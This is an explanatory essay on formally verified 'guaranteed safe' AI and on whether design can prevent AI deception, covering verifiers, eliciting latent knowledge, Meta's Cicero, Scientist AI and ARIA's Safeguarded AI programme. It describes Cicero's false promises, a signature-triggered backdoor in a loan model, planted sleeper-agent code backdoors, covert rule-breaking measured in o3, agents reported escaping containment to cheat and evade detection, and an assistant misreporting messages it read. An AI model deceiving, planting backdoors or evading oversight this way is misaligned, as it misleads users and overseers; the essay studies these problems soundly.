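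Both methods can guarantee that an agent takes only permitted actions, but a permitted action can still do harm. Suppose a clinic lets an agent save electricity by switching off the cooling in its vaccine fridge for up to 30 minutes at a time. The vaccines spoil above 8 °C, and the fridge warms by 0.1 °C a minute with the cooling off.

If the fridge is at 4 °C, half an hour without cooling brings it to 7 °C and the vaccines are fine, but if it starts at 6 °C, it reaches 9 °C and they are ruined. The agent sends the same permitted command in both cases, so a rule that excludes the harm has to include some facts about fridges.

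Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around such facts. They describe three components, which for the fridge might look like this:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. With the cooling off, the temperature rises by at most 0.1 °C a minute.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. The temperature never exceeds 8 °C.
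- The **verifier** produces evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. Here it could approve switching off for m minutes only if the current temperature plus 0.1 × m is at most 8.

At 4 °C, this rule would allow 40 minutes, so the clinic's limit of 30 still applies. At 6 °C it allows only 20.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to err on the side of caution. The words "at most" make this model cautious, because a fridge that warms more slowly than the model allows is still safe. But if a nurse leaves the door open and the fridge warms by 0.2 °C a minute, it goes from 4 °C to 10 °C in half an hour, even though the proof contains no mistake. A more cautious model covers more of what might happen but leaves the agent less room to be useful. If the clinic put 0.2 into the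 model, the agent could switch off the cooling for only 20 minutes, starting from 4 °C.

A system can be "guaranteed safe" in this sense even though harm remains possible. The evidence can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or even an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. For example, a fridge proven to have less than a one in 100,000 chance of overheating in a year would qualify.

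### Why testing wasn't enough for them

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide the level of confidence in AI that society expects for aircraft or nuclear power stations. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car might cover a million miles without a fault, but other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars, and the test results would then no longer reflect real driving conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to change its surroundings in this way routinely.

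They cite bridges as a hopeful precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using models in design, but it is weaker support for proofs, because an engineer's calculation gives a good estimate of when a bridge will fail, not a guarantee. Engineers add generous margins for that reason.

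### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Critics made much the same point later in 2024, arguing that proofs are about symbols and that no machine then in use came with a proof about what it would do in the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the Perseverance rover's onboard software before it landed on Mars in 2021, but the result covered errors in the program, not a broken transistor or the landing itself. According to one analysis the critics cited, software accounted for about a fifth of the risk of losing a Mars mission, so perfect software would leave most of that risk in place.

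Critics of guaranteed safe AI also thought the most serious threats were the hardest to model. Supporters had suggested proving that a DNA synthesis machine would not produce anything dangerous. The critics replied that predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating the human body's roughly 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Even a perfect simulator would need initial data, and researchers had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. Misinformation might be even harder to model, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when posted in the wrong context.

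A proof does not need the complete simulation that critics demand. The fridge model leaves out molecules because a limit on how fast the fridge warms is enough. A DNA machine could also have a cautious model, such as one that treats every sequence as dangerous unless it is on a list of known harmless ones. But a machine that printed only listed sequences would be useless for much of biology. For threats like this, the critics seem right in practice, because a model simple enough to prove things about has to rule out most of what people want to do.

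### The reply and the rejoinders

One of the proposal's seventeen authors replied publicly, arguing mainly that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems because engineers can design new ones to be verifiable. This is also the answer to objections based on Rice's theorem. The author added that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. The author also cited a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would make verification take little work.

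The forecast about theorem proving has held up very well. Claude has since verified parts of 123 software libraries and found the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. But the critics had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. Faster proofs don't resolve their doubt that AI would help in time with modelling the world and deciding what to forbid.

The point about physics led to a long argument about whether someone who knew only the fundamental equations could work out how water freezes under pressure. One critic said they couldn't, because in practice scientists choose their approximations by looking at experiments. A defender of the physics answered that the equations would give the right freezing point on a computer of unlimited power, but conceded that this probably didn't make formal verification practical. The concession matters more than the disagreement because formal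 verification requires a model that real computers can run.

Another rejoinder was about software alone, which should be the easiest part of the world to model. A programmer can prove that a program meets its specification. But to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through ordinary requests, the programmer would need a description of every other system on the internet and every way to harm it. A program that contacts no other system avoids this problem, but few people want such a program.

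When pressed on this, the author who had replied described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from AI. Software would have no security holes, hardware would leak no secrets, and an untrusted AI could submit a design with a proof, which a small trusted program would check. This aim is much more plausible, and the verified libraries are an early example. A critic objected that a hostile AI could build its own hidden facilities outside any protected infrastructure. The author agreed that this might be a huge problem and expected the years before such protection was universal to be the most dangerous.

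### Safeguarded AI in 2026

By then Dalrymple had started Safeguarded AI, a programme to put these ideas into practice at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme has a budget of £59 million and has changed a good deal since its launch in 2024.

ARIA's programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas like power grids under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to persuade people that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes before it is carried out. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because general AI models looked likely to gain many of the necessary skills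 soon anyway.

ARIA then dropped its next call for projects that control physical systems. The programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that those projects were meant to demonstrate a less risky way of providing AI than a general chatbot. That plan assumed the most dangerous models would not be openly available, and rapid progress had undermined this assumption. Existing projects, including one on supply chains for medicines, continue to their planned end.

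Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The money from the cancelled part now goes to open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

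In a further call for proposals on its funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme seeks machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each verified system. This combination gives some reason for optimism. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

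ARIA doesn't say it made these changes because modelling the world proved too hard, but the programme has moved towards software, where the critics thought proofs worked best. Researchers are still developing a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physics and chance, and Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. For sciences such as climate modelling and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. Such a proof could show that the parts of an epidemic model don't contradict one another, but people would still have to compare the model's predictions with a real epidemic.

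## Whether design can rule out deception

An agent that takes only permitted actions can still mislead people, since showing text to its owner is usually one of those actions. Containment verification leaves deception out of scope. To rule it out, a developer would first need an exact definition of deception, and the best available definition depends on what both parties believe and what the deceiver wants.

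### A definition tried on a small game

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published a formal definition in 2023. It uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of how facts and players' choices affect one another. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise it. One agent deceives another about a statement if:

1. the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision;
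2. the target believes the statement, and it is false;
3. the deceiver doesn't believe it.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false. An agent intends an outcome if it chose its behaviour to get that outcome, so it would be willing to behave differently if the outcome were certain anyway.

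In their example, an army is strong in 90% of games and weak in the rest. The army knows which, but its enemy doesn't. The army defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 point for doing what suits it (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Suppose the enemy attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army then faces these scores:

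| Weak army's choice | Enemy's response | Army's score |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | No attack | 2 |
| Retreat | Attack | 1 |
| Retreat, if the enemy were certain not to attack | No attack | 3 |

The weak army defends. The enemy acts as though the army were strong, and would have attacked if it had observed weakness, so it falsely believes the army is strong. The army doesn't share that belief. The last row shows that the army would have retreated if there had been no attack to prevent, so it defended with the intention of preventing one.

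Now suppose weak armies prefer defending. The army makes the same move and the enemy draws the same false conclusion, but there is no deception, because the army would have defended anyway. The two games look identical from outside, so a monitor that watches a single run, like the ones Schneider analysed, can't distinguish them.

The same difficulty arises if the inbox assistant reports that it read all 40 messages when it opened only 20. It may have wanted the owner to stop checking, lost track of what it had done, or simply written the sentence that usually ends such a report. Only the first is deception, but the report would read the same to the owner in all three cases.

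### Eliciting latent knowledge

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, and none of them is labelled as a belief. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report the information it holds about things people can't observe.

LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes ARC's main example, in which a model predicts what cameras will show and a planner looks for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some actions tamper with the cameras, so the picture looks fine whatever is happening in the room. Predicting that picture requires some internal record of the tampering. The developers want to ask the model about the tampering, so they train it on questions whose answers they can check. But a model can answer all of those correctly either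 by reporting the information it holds or by predicting what a person watching the cameras would say. The two strategies give different answers only when the person is wrong, which is when the developers most need an honest answer.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a theorem that formalizes this worry. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. Suppose the people or programs grading the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training method does not favor one agent over another when both perform equally well. Training may then produce an agent that predicts the grader instead of an honest one. If the graders make learnable mistakes during training, every agent that scores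 as well as possible is dishonest.

An engineer might correctly label thousands of short programs as working or broken. A model trained on those labels could learn to recognise broken programs, or programs that the engineer would call broken. Its labels would be the same either way until a program had a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, not that it is likely. A method that examines the network's internals might still select the honest agent, even when the honest and dishonest agents behave identically in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this. They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may not hold for an AI whose concepts differ from ours.

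The other parts of the definition are also hard to check. Testing for intention means rerunning the model in a situation where it would get the outcome anyway, and the model may recognise the test as artificial. The developer can't directly observe what the target believes, and usually doesn't know what that person would have done with better information.

### Cicero's promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, an AI that played it online with people and scored more than twice the human average over 40 games. Meta built a kind of honesty into the design. A planning program chose Cicero's intended moves, and a language model wrote messages based on them. Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to.

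*AI Deception* (2023) collects cases where design failed to rule out deception. Playing France in Diplomacy, Cicero agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea, then told England it would help defend that area. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a technical fault interrupted another game, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

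The design left at least three gaps. It tied a message to Cicero's plan at that moment, and the plan could change before the move. One of its developers acknowledged this, saying that Cicero would never intentionally betray an ally but sometimes changed its mind. The design also tied messages only to planned moves, so it didn't constrain other claims, such as having a girlfriend. And the language model had learned from examples to match its messages to the plan, so a mismatch was still possible.

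It is harder to say whether Cicero deceived anyone in Ward's sense. The transcripts contain false statements, but they don't show what Cicero would have written if England had been certain to leave the North Sea undefended. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) is more careful and doesn't assume that a broken commitment was a lie. It reports two dozen games in which human players marked messages they thought deceptive, and concludes that Cicero won through strategy and was still limited at deception and persuasion. The dramatic examples therefore probably exaggerate Cicero's skill as a liar, but they are enough to refute a claim that its design prevented false promises.

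Meta could have made it impossible for Cicero, its Diplomacy-playing AI, to break a promise. An ordinary program could have written each promise from a fixed list of moves and then submitted only the moves it had promised. Cicero would then have kept its promises even to a player it had just found preparing to attack it. It could still have misled people by leaving things out.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

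Another approach is to build an AI that has no goals, and so no reason to deceive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, and describes it as "non-agentic by design". It would estimate probabilities and explain data, and could check the actions of AI agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

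The fullest safety argument so far comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The design has four main parts:

1. Software labels each item of training data as either an observed fact or something that somebody said. "Your appointment is on Thursday" becomes "the clinic wrote that the appointment is on Thursday", and whether it really is on Thursday becomes a separate unknown.
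2. The predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give for such unknowns, starting from broad initial assumptions and a fixed set of data.
3. Training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people see its predictions.
4. Ordinary code around the predictor withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm too far.

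If this worked, the condition about intention would fail, because nothing in training would give the predictor a preference about what its readers do.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm above an accepted limit despite the check in step 4. Sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Before training, let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the share in each band is at most C × R, and the overall share is an average over the bands, so

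probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is "algebraic" once you grant the assumption about C. They add that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but couldn't confirm it by themselves.

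So the safety case rests on informal reasons to think both numbers are small. For C, the reason is that training gets no signal about consequences, so it could find dangerous predictors only by accident. For R, the paper's example is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

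The paper calls this number illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. That assumption would be unsafe, because a single fault, such as underrating the risk whenever a user sounds cheerful, could cause thousands of those mistakes at once. If one predictor in 100 had that fault, R could be close to 1% instead of 10^−20,000. The paper accepts in its appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors line up with directions in which the training loss barely changes. This seems to me the weakest point in the argument, because errors in trained networks often share a cause.

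A simpler result applies only to ideal training. With unlimited computation, the predictor would converge on the Bayesian answers, and the whole system would be as safe as one that used those answers exactly. This result doesn't need the assumption about C, but it does assume that the exact answers are good enough for the check in step 4, and they may be wrong where the data are poor. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, human misuse or agents built around the predictor. So far, the labelling software in step 1 exists only as a list of requirements.

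Friedl and colleagues state that their impossibility result also covers Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. The predictor must express its reasoning as explicit statements whose probabilities feed into its final answer, so a false explanation should reduce its accuracy. The ideal predictor is also unique, so a perfect training process wouldn't be indifferent in the way Friedl's theorem requires. But this helps only if the statement "the appointment is on Friday" means the same thing inside the network as it does to the owner. Bengio and colleagues list that as an assumption and concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

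*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a predictor that answers questions in a persistent world is still an agent, and that its actions are the text it produces. For example, if the predictor announces a 95% chance that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it announces 5%, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy can't settle which one to publish. Scientist AI leaves that choice to the surrounding code, which follows written rules that people can inspect. I think this is an improvement over leaving it to a trained network, but the system as a whole still chooses between outcomes.

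Ball and colleagues raise the same objection to Scientist AI as to powerful filters. Its designers accept that a predictor guarding an agent must be as intelligent as the agent, so it is unclear why anyone would still need the agent. One possible answer is that checking a plan can be easier than finding it. *AI Safety* (2026) more modestly describes the design as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

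The design also requires a lot of extra work. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), approaches that aim for safety by design mostly avoid neural networks or depart far from the usual training recipe. Scientist AI's predictor can't start from an existing language model, because that model has already learned to imitate people.

### Taking away the means

A developer can also try to prevent deception by limiting what the model can output, without changing its motives. Short outputs do make it harder to send a detailed manipulative argument, but a single "yes" to "is this safe?" can still be a lie. The army in the war game had only two possible signals, and those were enough to mislead. A model that answers twenty yes-or-no questions can give about a million combinations of answers.

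Sahbane and colleagues tested a more thorough version by training the army as though its choice had no effect on the enemy. It learned to retreat when weak, which is honest. In their other game, one player sees a number from 0 to 2 and signals to a second player, who bets on the number. The first player scores only through the second player's bet, and in a tenth of the rounds it can score more by misleading the second player. When the first player was trained as though its signals had no effect on the bet, it had nothing to learn, so its signals were useless. The same method would stop an AI from teaching or warning people.

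A less drastic method kept the signals useful in both games. It checked each candidate strategy against the definition of deception in every starting situation and rejected the deceptive ones. But the second game has only six starting situations, and the method needs a full description of how the other player will respond. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that the check might become intractable in realistic cases.

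The inbox assistant can use an ordinary program, instead of the model, to count the messages the model opened and display "20 of 40 opened". Nothing the model writes can change that number, so the developer can honestly claim that the displayed count always matches the log. The model could still open a message and ignore it. If it can add text beside the count, it could also write that the counter is broken. And the program can report only what it can record, while the owner probably wanted to know which messages mattered.

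### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspecting a trained model for hidden behaviour can fail completely when the person who trained it is dishonest. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or refuses loans.

1. The company creates a pair of keys for digital signatures. The secret key makes signatures, and the public key checks them.
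2. It adds a check to the loan program. If the least significant digits of an application contain a valid signature on the rest, the program reverses its decision.
3. The company sells a service that makes tiny changes to rejected applications, such as a few cents on the amount, so that they carry a signature.

The program processes every other application normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the program misbehaves. If the signature scheme is secure, no practical amount of testing will reveal the backdoor.

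Someone reading the program might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues built another backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector who has every number in the model and all the training data. It works for a method called random Fourier features, which begins by drawing random numbers. The dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution with a secret pattern and follows the rest of the procedure exactly. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A similar construction for a simple neural network uses a different hardness assumption. If either assumption proved false, inspectors might gain a way to find the corresponding backdoor.

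Most of the possible remedies don't depend on detecting the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, but this doesn't help if the bank is paying for the company's expertise in choosing a procedure. It could train the model a little further, but signature-based backdoors can survive that. It could also add random noise to each application, but this works only if it knows roughly how large the secret changes are.

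These results rule out a general procedure that could inspect any finished model and certify that it has no hidden behaviour. They concern classifiers and a malicious trainer, so they don't show that ordinary training produces hidden behaviour, or that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

### Arvan's argument about tests

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, goes much further in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, arguing that no research can establish whether a model will misbehave until it is too late. A model might have learned to be truthful always, or to be truthful only until it gains power over people and to lie from then on. In his example, it gains that power at midnight on 1 January 2026, and every observation before then fits both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works equally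 well with a later one. Arvan concludes that calling AI aligned with human values is an illusion.

Arvan is right about the limits of testing. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many rules, and some of those rules lead to bad behaviour later. Philosophers have long known this as the problem of induction, and it applies to kettles as much as to language models. People still trust kettles because some of the rules that fit the evidence are far less plausible than others. That reasoning is weaker for an AI that might recognise a test and behave well to pass it, a possibility Arvan stresses.

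A better reply is that tests aren't the only evidence. The assistant with no send function has never sent mail, and this record also fits the rule "never send mail until 2030". But anyone who reads its code can see that it won't send mail in 2030 either. Arvan says that studying a model's internals can't help because researchers always see a tiny subset of situations. That is true when researchers watch a network process examples, but a proof about how a system works can cover every input. Nobody has such a proof that a large language model won't deceive, so Arvan's pessimism is more accurate in practice than his argument for it.

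Inspection can still provide useful evidence short of proof. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, argue that tracing the computations inside a network can reveal the causes of deceptive reasoning, which a model's outputs may conceal. In a 2024 experiment that closely resembles Arvan's example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But in follow-up work, Anthropic found that a simple classifier using the network's internal numbers could predict very accurately when such a model was about to misbehave. The researchers warned that this behaviour, which they had planted, might be easier to detect than behaviour that arose naturally.

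*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a conclusion like Arvan's with a different argument. It proves that any algorithm for labelling agents safe or unsafe gets some agent wrong. The proof uses the same kind of self-reference as the proof of Rice's theorem and, like that theorem, implies nothing about any particular agent. The paper argues that judging only a smaller class of agents just moves the difficulty to deciding which agents belong to it. This objection is fair for an inspector who receives unknown agents, but a designer can build an agent to belong to the class from the start.

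### How far trained honesty carries over

Most developers rely on training to make their models honest, and that training can work well even in situations it didn't cover. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, trained models to avoid secretly breaking rules or withholding information. On tests unlike the training examples, OpenAI's o3 model took such covert actions 0.4% of the time, down from 13%. At that rate, an assistant would still act covertly about 4,000 times in a million similar tasks. The models also behaved better when they recognised they were being tested, so the rate in ordinary use might be higher.

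The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September, describes incidents in the preceding months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some agents coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. These incidents don't show how often agents deceive people, and different training might have prevented some of them. But they happened in conditions the developers hadn't planned for, where good behaviour in training is least reliable as evidence of how an agent will act.

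Training of this kind makes deceptive outputs less likely, but the model can still produce them. After opening 20 messages, it could still write "I read all 40 messages", depending on how its training carries over to that inbox, but the counter beside the model's message will show 20 whatever it writes.
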